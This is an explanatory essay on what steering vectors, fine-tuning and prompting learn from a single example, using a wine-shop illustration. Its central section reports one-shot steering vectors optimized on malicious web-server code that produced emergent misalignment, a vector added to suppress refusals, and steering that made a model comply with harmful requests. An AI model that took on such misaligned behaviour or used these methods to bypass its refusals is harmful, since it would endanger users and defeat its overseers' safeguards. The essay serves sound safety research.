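# What a behavioural intervention learns when it is specified by a single example

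## What one example leaves open, and three ways to act on it

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it responds to. Developers often want a trained model to behave slightly differently, such as by giving shorter answers or refusing a certain kind of request. An intervention is a deliberate change to the model's weights, prompt or internal computations, and the target behaviour is what the developer wants that change to produce. The intervention's specification consists of the examples the developer builds it from and any instructions that accompany them.

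Retraining a model on a task usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Researchers have since tried using just one, and some report large effects. A single example is easy to write and inspect, but it is consistent with many different behaviours, so something other than the example has to determine which of them the model adopts.

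### The wine example

Suppose a user asks an assistant which wine to bring to a dinner. The assistant replies in two sentences. The first recommends a Beaujolais, and the second asks how much the user wants to spend. The developer wants more replies like this one.

More like it in what respect? At least four rules fit:

- Be brief, and answer everything in two sentences.
- End every reply with a question to the user.
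- Ask about money when someone is shopping.
- Talk about wine.

The exchange fits all of these rules, so it gives no reason to prefer one. It also fits others (recommend French products, avoid technical vocabulary, ask about money whenever dinner comes up). A new shop assistant who overheard the exchange would probably choose the third rule, but that guess would come from knowing about shops and customers.

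In machine learning, this problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it could produce many distinct models that score equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. A procedure that uses only those scores picks one of these models arbitrarily, and the models can behave quite differently when the inputs change. With only one wine exchange, there is no held-out data to score.

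Bayes' rule makes the point more exactly. For two candidate rules A and B,

log [p(A | example) / p(B | example)] = log [p(A) / p(B)] + log [p(example | A) / p(example | B)]

The left side is how strongly one should favour A after seeing the example. The first term on the right is how strongly one favoured it before, and the last is the evidence. If both rules make the wine reply about equally likely, the evidence term is close to zero and the example barely changes the preference. More examples help only if the rules assign them different probabilities, and the number needed depends on how many rules are being considered.

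### Steering, fine-tuning and prompting

A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, its activations. In activation steering the developer picks a layer and adds a fixed vector to those numbers while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and a for the steering strength. When v represents a character trait, a positive value of a amplifies the trait and a negative value suppresses it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

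There is more than one way to get v from very little data. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on a contrast pair, two prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky (2025) used gradient descent, a procedure of repeated small corrections, to find a vector that made one chosen output likely on one input. Either method would work on the wine exchange, and the developer would then add the same v whatever the user asks. When Turner and colleagues steered a model with a vector about weddings and had it continue the words "I went up to my friend and said", it started talking about a wedding. A vector that captured the topic of the wine exchange, but none of its sales manners, would presumably make the model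 bring up wine in the same way.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. Write x for the user's request, y for the two-sentence reply and θ for all the weights together. The loss L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ) is small when the model gives the reply a high probability. One step of training moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers this loss fastest:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change with each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to shopping or to brevity. Whether the step also affects the answer to some other request is a matter of geometry. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, write out the standard approximation. If M(θ) is the loss on a different request and reply, then after a small step on the wine example

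M(θ′) ≈ M(θ) − η ∇M(θ) · ∇L(θ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the wine example also makes the other reply more likely, and if they are at right angles, it barely changes that reply's probability. The behaviour therefore spreads to replies whose gradients overlap with the example's, and those overlaps come from earlier training. The developer did not choose them and cannot identify them by looking at the example.

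Prompting leaves the model's parameters, θ, unchanged. The developer puts the wine exchange, e, before each new request, and the model computes p(y | e, x; θ) instead of p(y | x; θ). An exchange placed there for the model to imitate is called a demonstration. Brown and colleagues call this "one-shot" prompting, although their version also includes a plain-language description of the task. That description matters a good deal here, because writing "ask shoppers about their budget" above the wine exchange eliminates most of the competing rules without relying on the example.

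The three methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest. *Learning without training* (2025) derives a way to treat each prompt token as a small update to one layer's weights, although the stored weights don't change. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) connects prompting with steering through the attention head, the component a token uses to draw information from earlier tokens. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, adding a vector to one existing token changes a head's output exactly as adding a token to the prompt would. The proof covers one layer with the surrounding activations held fixed, so it doesn't establish that steering and prompting are equivalent for a whole model. In their experiments, the match generally got worse as the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens grew.

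Bayes' rule gives a third comparison, probably the most useful one for the wine problem. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering shifts the prior term by the same amount for every input, while demonstrations add to the evidence term. They fitted this account to models answering yes-or-no questions in the character of a persona, varying the steering strength and the number of demonstrations (up to 128). Its predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out probabilities. On this account, the wine exchange used as a demonstration adds nearly equal evidence for all four rules, so which rule the model follows depends mostly on its prior. A steering vector could change that prior directly, provided it points at the right rule. However, the experiments compared a persona with its absence,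 which is an easier case than distinguishing several rules that all fit the same demonstration.

### How much each method can change, and for how long

Prompting trains no numbers, and a steering vector has very few. In GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights that Turner and colleagues used, the vector has 1,600 numbers, or one for roughly every 940,000 weights. In the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, it would have 12,288, or about one for every 14 million. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA falls in between, because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that adapt them. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with LoRA in its smallest form, rank one. For a square weight matrix 5,120 numbers on a side, a rank-one addition has 10,240 trainable numbers, compared with about 26 million in the matrix itself.

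These sizes suggest that the methods go wrong in different ways. In the discussion under Dunefsky's post, a commenter proposed that fine-tuning encourages a model to memorize its examples, while a single vector has too little capacity to do so and must encode something more general. Dunefsky largely agreed. The argument is plausible and consistent with the parameter counts, but nobody in that exchange tested it. A small number of parameters can still have a large effect. Those 1,600 numbers can act on every request the model receives, whereas a fine-tuned model with millions of altered weights might behave differently only when someone asks about wine.

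Fine-tuning lasts longest. The new weights apply to every user and conversation until someone restores the old ones or trains the model again. A demonstration works only while it is in the text the model is reading, so a conversation that starts without it starts with the original behaviour. Steering doesn't carry over to new conversations once the developer stops adding the vector, but its effects can continue within a single reply. Zhu and Zhu applied vectors only to a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even one token often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole reply. Later tokens draw on the altered activations, and each word already written becomes context for the next. Steering briefly at the start of a reply about bicycles could therefore still produce a question about the budget at the end.

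### Four outcomes and the inputs that separate them

The scope of a target behaviour is the set of inputs on which it should appear. The idea comes from model editing, which mostly tries to correct single facts in a model. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, use the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". Rephrasings of the question are in scope, and so is the question of where Johnson is prime minister, because the answer follows from the edit. They call an in-scope input hard when it takes some reasoning to see that the edit applies, and an out-of-scope input hard when it merely resembles the edit. They concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and handle this by training their editor on inputs already sorted into in-scope and out-of-scope.

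Logic determines much of an intervention's scope when the example is a fact, but none of it for the wine exchange, so the developer has to decide. If the target is the third rule, asking about money when someone is shopping, the intervention has four possible outcomes.

The model may have learned the intended scope. It may have memorized the example, so that it reproduces the reply to the original wine question but treats other shoppers as before. It may overgeneralize and ask people about their budget when they want to know why the sky is blue. Or the behaviour may depend on a spurious feature, a property of the example that isn't part of the target. Wine is the obvious candidate here, but it could also be length or format. The table shows when a model would ask about the budget in each case.

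| Request | Intended scope | Memorization | Overgeneralization | Spurious feature (wine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original wine question | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Which white wine should I buy to go with fish? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Which bicycle should I buy? | yes | no | yes | no |
| Why is the sky blue? | no | no | yes | no |
| How long does an opened bottle of wine keep? | no | no | yes | yes |

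The original question doesn't distinguish between any of the rules. The question about fish is a new in-scope input that exposes memorization, but a model that has learned a rule about wine still passes it. The question about the sky exposes overgeneralization, but the wine model passes that too. Telling a shopping rule from a wine rule requires an input on which they disagree, such as a question about a bicycle or an opened bottle. Real models will be messier than the columns, since a behaviour can spread too far in one direction and not far enough in another.

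The standard measures in model editing cover only part of this table. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) defines generalization as accuracy on inputs equivalent to the edit, and locality as the rate at which the model's answers to out-of-scope inputs stay the same. Both depend heavily on which inputs the tester picks. Mitchell and colleagues' editor, SERAC, uses a classifier to decide whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. It scored 89.3 for preserving the original behaviour on out-of-scope questions about neighbouring subjects. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) added questions about the same subject that had nothing to do with the edit, and SERAC scored 33.1 on those. The classifier had probably learned to go by the subject's name, which is the same mistake as in the opened-bottle case. Training it with extra negative examples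 raised the lower score to 63.4.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) directly measure which of two rules a model follows when the rules disagree. They gave models demonstrations in which both rules predict the same label, for example positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. They then tested the models on cases such as positive restaurant reviews, which would be labelled 1 by sentiment and 0 by topic. A rule's score is the share of these test inputs on which the model gives the label the rule predicts. With two labels, the two scores add up to one, and a score of one half means no preference. The wine example needs a separate count for each rule, because a free-form reply can be brief and also mention wine. It also needs the same counts from the unmodified model, which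 may already ask some shoppers about money.

Those counts would also show side behaviours, which are changes the developer did not ask for. If every answer shrinks to two sentences, the model has learned a second rule from the example. Side behaviours can be much worse than short answers. Fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data can make a model give malicious answers in unrelated settings. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* investigates this effect, known as emergent misalignment.

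### What "a single example" can mean

In the plainest sense, a single example is one the developer uses once. Matelsky and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3, a model with 3.82 billion weights, for one pass over one short text, then started again from the original model for the next text. A contrast pair that the model reads once is close to this.

More often, training repeats the example many times. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, made ten training passes over one refusal of a harmful request. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training favours the ones that earn a reward, involves much more repetition. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, copied one mathematics problem until it filled a batch of 128 and sampled eight answers to each copy. That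 makes 1,024 attempts per step, or more than 1.4 million across 1,400 steps. The attempts differ and each gets its own grade, so the model receives far more feedback than "one example" suggests.

An example can also be chosen by comparing many candidates. Wang and colleagues ranked 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during a 500-step training run on the whole pool, and took their best-known single examples from near the top. Zhang and colleagues picked their refusal from 256 candidates with a procedure that takes into account how the retrained model responds to other harmful requests and to its ordinary task. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) goes beyond selection and engineers a synthetic problem to combine several disciplines.

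The choice of example matters more in some cases than in others. Zhang and colleagues began with a model that further training had corrupted, so that it complied with 95.2 per cent of malicious requests. After they trained it on one refusal, it complied with between zero and 16.4 per cent, depending on which refusal they used. Wang and colleagues found that almost any problem in their pool gave a large improvement, apart from a few on which the model could hardly earn a reward. Where the choice does matter, the rejected candidates have helped to specify the behaviour. A developer who tries a hundred exchanges and keeps the one about wine, because only that one made the model ask bicycle buyers about money, has used information about bicycles to shape the training, even though no bicycle appears in the example.

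## A steering vector optimized to produce one piece of harmful code

A steering vector can be optimized from as little as one input and one chosen output. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky built four vectors this way, each from a request for web-server code and a harmful snippet. Dunefsky then steered a model while asking it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. If the target behaviour is writing the snippet, any change in those answers is overgeneralization.

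Dunefsky hoped that a vector built from one kind of harm would also bring out others. If it does, the model may have a single representation of misalignment, and a developer who found it could suppress every kind of harm at once. If the model represents each kind separately, the developer has to find them one by one and can never be sure of having found them all.

### Making the vectors

The model was Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba. In the prompt, the user asks for a Python web server, and the reply already contains the start of a harmless program. One of the four snippets would delete the server's files (deletion), another would send its account information to a visitor (account), a third would let a visitor run any command on it (command), and the fourth would open a remote connection for an attacker (remote access). Gradient descent produced one vector for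 each snippet.

The obvious objective is to make the snippet as probable as possible, but Dunefsky set a lower goal. The unsteered model first reads a prompt, x₁, that explicitly asks for harmful code, and Dunefsky records the log probability it gives to the snippet s. The optimization then uses a prompt, x₀, that asks for harmless code, and adjusts the vector v to minimize

L(v) = [log p(s | x₀; v) − 0.75 log p(s | x₁)]²

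Dunefsky calls this "satisficing", which means settling for good enough. The target probability is surprisingly low. In reply to a commenter, Dunefsky put the probability of one deletion command at about one in ten billion (10^−10), even after an instruction to write malicious code. The model could write many other malicious things in many other places, and after a long stretch of harmless code it may continue writing harmless code. Multiplying the log probability by 0.75 raises the probability to 10^−7.5, or about three in a hundred million. A vector that hits this target will almost never make the model write that exact command in that spot.

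The low target affects how the example generalizes. An optimizer that maximizes a probability keeps gaining from every detail it can encode, down to the snippet's punctuation. The squared loss has the gradient

∇L = 2 [log p(s | x₀; v) − 0.75 log p(s | x₁)] ∇ log p(s | x₀; v)

The bracketed term is zero at the target, so further detail doesn't lower the loss, and overshooting raises it. A vector can reach the target by making all sorts of malicious code more likely, without singling out one snippet. Because the target comes from a model instructed to write harmful code, the vector roughly substitutes for that instruction.

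However, a narrow vector that raised only this snippet's probability to three in a hundred million would also have zero loss. Dunefsky reports that the procedure did a good job of finding general harmful behaviour, but doesn't compare it with plain maximization. Dunefsky also chose the procedure by trying different settings and keeping what seemed to induce emergent misalignment best, so the specification included an objective picked for breadth as well as the single example.

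### What the steered model wrote

The test used eight open-ended questions from the study by Betley and colleagues that first described emergent misalignment, in models fine-tuned on insecure code. Dunefsky sampled 150 to 200 answers to each question. A second language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and Dunefsky discarded refusals and answers that scored below 50 for coherence. The remaining steered answers were generally far more likely to be harmful than the unsteered ones, though many were still harmless. Steered answers were also more often incoherent than unsteered ones.

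Dunefsky also counted telltale words in the first 100 answers to each question, this time without discarding any answers. The table gives some of the counts. The next subsection explains the "Refusal vector only" baseline.

| Question and word | Deletion | Account | Command | Remote access | Refusal vector only | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler of the world: "surveil" | 2 | 27 | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
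| Ruler of the world: "suppress" | 3 | 18 | 19 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One wish: "power" | 11 | 5 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Dinner party: "Hitler" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick money: "crypto" | 20 | 18 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Quick money: "scam" | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gender roles: "emotional" | 1 | 23 | 25 | 3 | 18 | 0 |
| Gender roles: "nurturing" | 2 | 33 | 26 | 7 | 26 | 0 |

Chance could easily explain one or two answers against none, but not 27. Dunefsky chose the words, presumably with some idea of what the steered answers contained, so the column of zeros on the right is weaker evidence than it looks. A word is also a crude sign of harm, because an answer can mention a scam to warn against it. That may be why the unsteered model mentioned scams four times.

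The vectors also had quite different effects. With the remote-access vector, the model put Hitler on the guest list in 17 answers, but it did so only once with each of the other three. The deletion vector often produced "power" and "crypto" but rarely surveillance. If all four vectors had induced the same general misalignment, their rows would probably be more similar.

None of the snippets contains anything about dictators or dinner guests. The model must have learned that material in its earlier training, along with whatever links it to malicious code. This suggests that the example selected a behaviour that was already available and taught the model very little.

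### Refusals and the missing control

Steering with a harmful-code vector alone often made the model refuse to answer. Dunefsky therefore optimized a second vector on a harmful request and an agreeable reply, and added it alongside the code vector in every harmful-code condition. This complicates the claim that one example was enough, because the full intervention drew on a web-server prompt with its snippet, an instruction to write harmful code, used for the target, and a second example used to keep the model from refusing.

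The answers about gender roles are poor evidence that harmful code leads to sexism. The refusal vector alone, with no harmful code involved, put "nurturing" into 26 of them and "emotional" into 18, while the unsteered model used neither word. The account and command vectors barely raised those counts, and adding the deletion vector brought them down to two and one.

"Surveil", "suppress" and "Hitler" are better evidence, because the refusal vector never produced them on its own. But the baseline doesn't show whether the code vector caused these answers or the two vectors caused them together. The code vector might make harmful answers more likely, and the refusal vector might allow the model to give them, in which case neither would have much effect alone.

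A more serious gap is that Dunefsky reports no vector optimized on harmless code. If a vector optimized on an ordinary snippet, such as one that logs visitors, also led to talk of surveillance, the cause would be the disturbance to the model's activations, or the push towards code, rather than the snippet's harmfulness. The closest thing to a control is a footnote in which Dunefsky mentions trying less obviously malicious code and seeing no sign of emergent misalignment. This suggests that the content matters, but Dunefsky gives no figures. Dunefsky's explanation is that the steered model is less capable than GPT-4o, which Betley and colleagues used, and worse at recognizing malicious code.

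*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a control of this kind for a different sort of vector. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 prompts, and averaged the differences in their activations. They then added the resulting vectors to the original model. The share of coherent harmful answers rose from zero to 23.32 per cent on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and from zero to 35.33 per cent on HEx-PHI, a similar set. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable increase. So pushing a model towards code is not enough in general to cause such an increase, at least for vectors made this way.

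That only partly fills the gap in Dunefsky's experiment, because each of these vectors was made from thousands of prompts rather than a single example. The outcome is also different. These vectors made the model comply with harmful requests, whereas Dunefsky's questions were innocent and the harm came unprompted. Cao and colleagues themselves note that emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary jailbreak, and that a model can show it while still refusing harmful requests. Dunefsky's code vectors also had the opposite effect on refusals, making the model refuse so often that they had to be paired with another vector.

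### Four vectors and one direction

If the model had one direction for misalignment, and each optimization found it, the four harmful-code vectors would point the same way. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Dunefsky found similarities between them from 0.217 to 0.374, with a median of 0.272. Dunefsky also optimized a vector to make the model answer "Killing all humans" to a question about passing the time. Its similarity to the harmful-code vectors ranged from 0.080 to 0.115.

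These similarities are low, and Dunefsky concludes that the representation is not unique. They are still well above chance, because two random vectors with the same number of components (5,120) typically have a similarity of about 0.01, positive or negative.

Suppose each code vector, scaled to length one, is the sum of a shared part of length c and a private part at right angles to everything else. The similarity between any two code vectors is then c². The median similarity of 0.272 gives c ≈ 0.52, so two vectors that look nearly unrelated could each have a shared part about half as long as the full vector. Under the same assumptions, the "Killing all humans" vector has a much smaller component in the shared direction, about 0.18.

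It is unclear what the shared component represents. All four code vectors came from a request for a Python web server, so some of their overlap could reflect that topic. The fifth vector's small overlap with them is more interesting because it shares neither the prompt nor the code, but it was made with the same method. Any vector that forces an unlikely output might overlap with the others that much. A vector optimized to produce harmless code would have been a useful comparison here too.

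Averaging vectors can help find a shared direction, because the components unique to each vector partly cancel. In the simple model, the average of four vectors has a similarity of 0.77 to the shared component, compared with 0.52 for each vector alone. After a commenter suggested it, Dunefsky averaged the harmful-code vectors and skimmed some of the answers. The steered model still proposed enslaving humanity. This is consistent with a shared direction, but a skim doesn't show whether the average worked better than the individual vectors.

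Work on fine-tuned models gives more support for a common misalignment direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a direction that misaligns an ordinary chat model when added to its activations. Removing the direction from an emergently misaligned model re-aligns it, and the direction from one fine-tuned model also works on models fine-tuned on other data. Low similarity between one-shot vectors is compatible with a common direction, since each vector also contains a good deal about its own example. But the post also extracts narrower directions, for misalignment about gender, medicine and money, and steering with these gives narrower misbehaviour, so the common direction is evidently not the only one.

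*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Using LoRA to fine-tune a single layer of a 32-billion-parameter relative of Dunefsky's model caused emergent misalignment. Vectors extracted from the fine-tuned layers partly reproduced it in the original model, but to match the misalignment of the fine-tuned versions, they had to be so strong that the answers became less coherent. The vector from one of the four layers caused no misalignment.

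### What steering strength changes

Dunefsky varied the strength of the remote-access vector on the question about ruling the world and found that this changed the kind of behaviour the model showed, as well as the amount. At low strength, most answers were harmless. As the strength rose, more answers discussed suppressing dissent or similar ideas, and fewer were coherent. At high strength, the model wrote code, talked about hacking and repeatedly used the word "flag", probably because of the security contests called "capture the flag". Counts of general and security-related words confirmed the pattern, but only for one vector and one question.

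The same vector therefore produced broad misalignment at one strength and behaviour close to its training example at another, so what it "learned" depends on the strength used.

Dunefsky's "vague, extremely speculative hypothesis" is that the vector carries both general information (this is malicious) and specific information (this is an attack on a server). At low strength, the question would still influence the answer more than the vector does, and only the general information makes sense in an answer about government. The specific information would appear at high strength, when the vector outweighs the question.

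A little arithmetic shows how this could work. Let k be how strongly the vector promotes a behaviour per unit of strength, and c how strongly the question counts against it. At strength a, the log-odds of that behaviour over a normal answer are

a·k − c

Bigelow and colleagues' account of steering as a shift in the prior has this form. Tyranny is on topic for the ruler question, so its c is small, say 2, with k = 1. Hacking is far off topic, so its c might be 8, but the vector came from code and promotes hacking more strongly, so k might be 2. Tyranny then overtakes the normal answer at a strength of 2, and hacking overtakes tyranny at 6. These numbers are made up, but any similar numbers give the order that Dunefsky saw.

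They also predict that the narrow behaviour will appear at low strength on a request for code, because an attack on a server is no longer off topic there. Dunefsky planned experiments on the hypothesis but reports none in the post.

Cao and colleagues also varied the strength of their vectors. On StrongREJECT, 0.32 per cent of answers were both coherent and harmful at strength 1, 37.38 per cent at 2.5, 12.78 per cent at 3 and none at 5. The rise looks like a threshold, but with so few settings it could also be a steep slope. The share then fell because the answers became incoherent, not because the model became safer. Average coherence dropped from about 94 at strength 1 to about 4 at strength 5, where only four of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. The exact curve also depends on the set-up, since the main experiment gave 23.32 per cent at strength 3, nearly twice the figure in the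 sweep.

Their results don't show whether narrow behaviour takes over at high strength, because the measure drops incoherent answers. They do show that steering can leave out much of the narrow task. The fine-tuned model often brought code into answers that didn't call for it. Among harmful answers to StrongREJECT, a judge scored this intrusion at 40.32 out of 100 for the fine-tuned model and 11.44 for the steered one. When a user asked for fake reviews of a phone repair shop, the original model refused, the fine-tuned model wrote web-template code, and the steered model wrote the reviews.

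### Why one example was enough

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning needs a diverse set of harmful examples to cause emergent misalignment. A commenter from that team asked under Dunefsky's post how a single example could be enough, and suggested the capacity argument already mentioned, that a single vector, unlike a model's weights, can't memorize its example.

This is wrong as a claim about storage. Three years earlier, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) had optimized vectors of at most 768 numbers to make the smallest GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences. A vector added at a middle layer could recover its sentence essentially perfectly, for sentences of up to 128 tokens. In a test on 64 sentences from books, the optimization succeeded from all eight random starting points for 63 sentences.

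Larger models can recover far more information from one vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a vector that takes the place of one input token. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from it with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The limit was 792 tokens for random words, where knowing English helps little. They estimate that the vector supplies nearly 4,900 bits of information about a passage from a book.

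Dunefsky's deletion command needs very little of that capacity. Raising an output's probability from one in ten billion to certainty takes log₂(10^10) bits, or about 33. The command is presumably even less likely on the harmless prompt, so the true figure would be higher, and a vector added inside a different model may hold less information than an extra input token. Even so, the vector seems to have more than enough capacity.

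A steering vector can store the snippet, but it can't store the condition "only when someone wants a web server", because the developer adds the vector to every request. Later layers of the model may supply that condition, since they combine the vector with the rest of the context. If they don't, whatever the vector encodes will affect other answers, as the hacking did at high strength. So a weaker version of the commenter's conclusion may be right, that a vector can memorize an output but has trouble confining it to one input.

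A behaviour trained with few parameters won't necessarily generalise usefully, either. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a vector of 2,048 numbers, trained on 48,000 examples to make a model imitate a randomly generated neural network. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind as the training data but failed on perturbed inputs, where a model trained in another way did better.

Dunefsky's second explanation for the lack of memorization was the low target probability. This fits well with earlier work, in which Subramani and colleagues maximized the likelihood of their sentences and got near-perfect copies, while Dunefsky stopped far short of maximizing likelihood and got general misbehaviour. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A direct test would optimize vectors for the same snippet on the same model with both objectives. Dunefsky promised to try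 something similar, but the post contains no result.

The commenter also wondered whether "I say bad things" is a simpler concept for the model than "I insert remote connections into people's code". Dunefsky was inclined to say yes, because optimizing for many different outputs produces vectors for general bad behaviour, while nothing similar seems to hold for any one specific attack. This amounts to a strong prior towards general malice. If general malice is the easiest way to make malicious code more likely, optimizing on one example will tend to find it. Dunefsky hesitated to go further without a rigorous way to measure the information involved.

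*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) gives the idea some support. It describes vectors learned from one prompt with no target output, optimized only to change the model's later activations as much as possible. Some of these vectors overrode safety training. Since nobody had specified that behaviour, it must already have been easy to elicit. Dunefsky suggests using a similar objective to find vectors that work in many contexts, which might produce general misalignment without the drift into hacking.

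### One image and a rival rule

Optimized one-shot vectors can also serve ordinary purposes. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, tried to stop vision-language models from describing things that aren't in an image. Their example was a photograph of giraffes with two captions written by the model, one accurate and one that wrongly mentioned an ostrich. They optimized a vector of 4,096 numbers to make the accurate caption more likely and the inaccurate one less likely, then added it to the image tokens for every new picture.

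They reasoned that a single data point might not lead to a good solution in a limited number of steps, so they added a regularizer, a term in the loss that keeps the vector close to a reference. To get the reference, they had an image generator redraw the scene from the model's caption and compared the encodings of the real and redrawn pictures. They scaled the term to be about as large as the rest of the loss, so it added substantially to what the example specified.

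On LLaVA-v1.5, the share of sentences mentioning an absent object fell from 53.0 to 28.8 per cent. The model still named 77.3 per cent of the objects that were there, down from 81.0. Using the reference without optimization reduced the share of sentences mentioning an absent object only to 47.8 per cent. The paper gives no result for optimization without the reference, so it doesn't show that the regularizer was necessary. The improvement was much smaller on another model, Qwen2-VL.

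The choice of image exposes an underspecification problem much like the one in the wine exchange. A caption without the ostrich fits both the rule "mention only what is there" and the rule "mention less". Shi and colleagues chose an image on which the model sometimes hallucinated and sometimes didn't. For comparison, they repeated the optimization with ten random images. The share of sentences that mentioned absent objects was about the same, at 24.6 per cent with random images and 25.8 per cent with their own method. But the model named only 67.4 per cent of the objects that were there with random images, against 77.6 per cent with their method. On average, then, a random image taught the model more of the rule "mention less", and counting only hallucinations would not have shown this.

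Shi and colleagues report that with yes-or-no questions, the optimization easily overfits, and the model ends up giving the same answer to every question.

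## Steering vectors from one pair of prompts or one prompt

An optimized one-shot vector needs a target output and many steps of gradient descent. Activation Addition, Turner and colleagues' method of subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, needs neither. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the standard version, which takes the activations from one layer and adds the difference at one token position:

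v = h(x₊) − h(x₋)

Here x₊ is the prompt that shows the behaviour and x₋ is the one that doesn't. These two prompts are the whole specification.

### What the difference contains

Suppose a model's activations are only four numbers, each measuring one property of the text. (Real activations have thousands of numbers, and a property is usually spread over many of them.) The developer wants the model to ask shoppers about money, so the first prompt is the wine exchange and the second is the same exchange without its last sentence.

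| | Asks about money | Is about wine | Ends with a question | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a Beaujolais, asks about the budget | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only recommends a Beaujolais | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The vector has no wine component because both prompts are about wine. A pair can therefore rule out some competing rules that a single example can't. But the vector also pushes the model to end with a question and to write more, and nothing in it marks the 3 as intended and the 2 and the 1 as accidents. It also doesn't contain the condition "when someone is shopping", since both prompts involve a shopper.

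Pairs from real datasets have the same problem. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) give an example question about whether the model wants more power, with a "yes" option labelled A and a "no" option labelled B. One copy of the question ends with "(A)" and the other with "(B)", so the difference between them includes the choice of letter as well as the attitude to power.

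### What averaging removes

Contrastive Activation Addition extends the method to many pairs. It subtracts the activations at the last token of each pair, averages the differences and adds the result at every token of the reply:

v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ₊) − h(xᵢ₋)]

Suppose the developer adds a second pair, about a bicycle, in which the reply that asks about money is the shorter one. Its difference might be (3, 0, 2, −1), which makes the average of the two differences (3, 0, 2, 0). The length component cancels, but the question component would stay at 2 even after a thousand more pairs written this way, because asking for someone's budget means asking a question. To remove it, the developer has to write a different kind of pair, such as one in which the reply that doesn't ask about money ends by asking what the user plans to eat.

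Each pair's difference is the sum of a part s that all the pairs share and an accidental part eᵢ. If the accidental parts are independent and have no preferred direction, their average over n pairs shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 pairs cut it to a tenth. Averaging doesn't shrink s, which contains the target behaviour and everything else that consistently goes with it.

### How many pairs the vector needs to settle

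Hao and colleagues compared the two methods on the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, using multiple-choice questions about traits such as honesty, extraversion and power-seeking. Their single-pair vectors came from general descriptions of a trait. For power-seeking, one prompt told the model to maximize its control over decisions, and the other told it to defer to humans. These vectors transferred poorly to the test questions, although on the 70B model they moved the answers in the intended direction.

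Only the averaged vectors came from the same kind of question as the test, so this comparison doesn't show that one pair is too few. In a second, more informative experiment, Hao and colleagues drew 1, 2, 3, 5 and more pairs from the multiple-choice data itself and measured how much each resulting vector changed the answers at various strengths. The curves began to converge beyond about 100 pairs, and vectors from 160 pairs performed almost identically to vectors from the whole training set.

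They also tested how steering affected the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows the average change from the unsteered model, in per cent, at a steering strength of 2.

| Pairs averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 34 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −30.7 | −8.9 | −4.8 | +3.2 | +3.6 | +3.4 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −60.0 | −31.6 | −17.3 | −9.0 | −9.3 | −8.4 | −8.4 |

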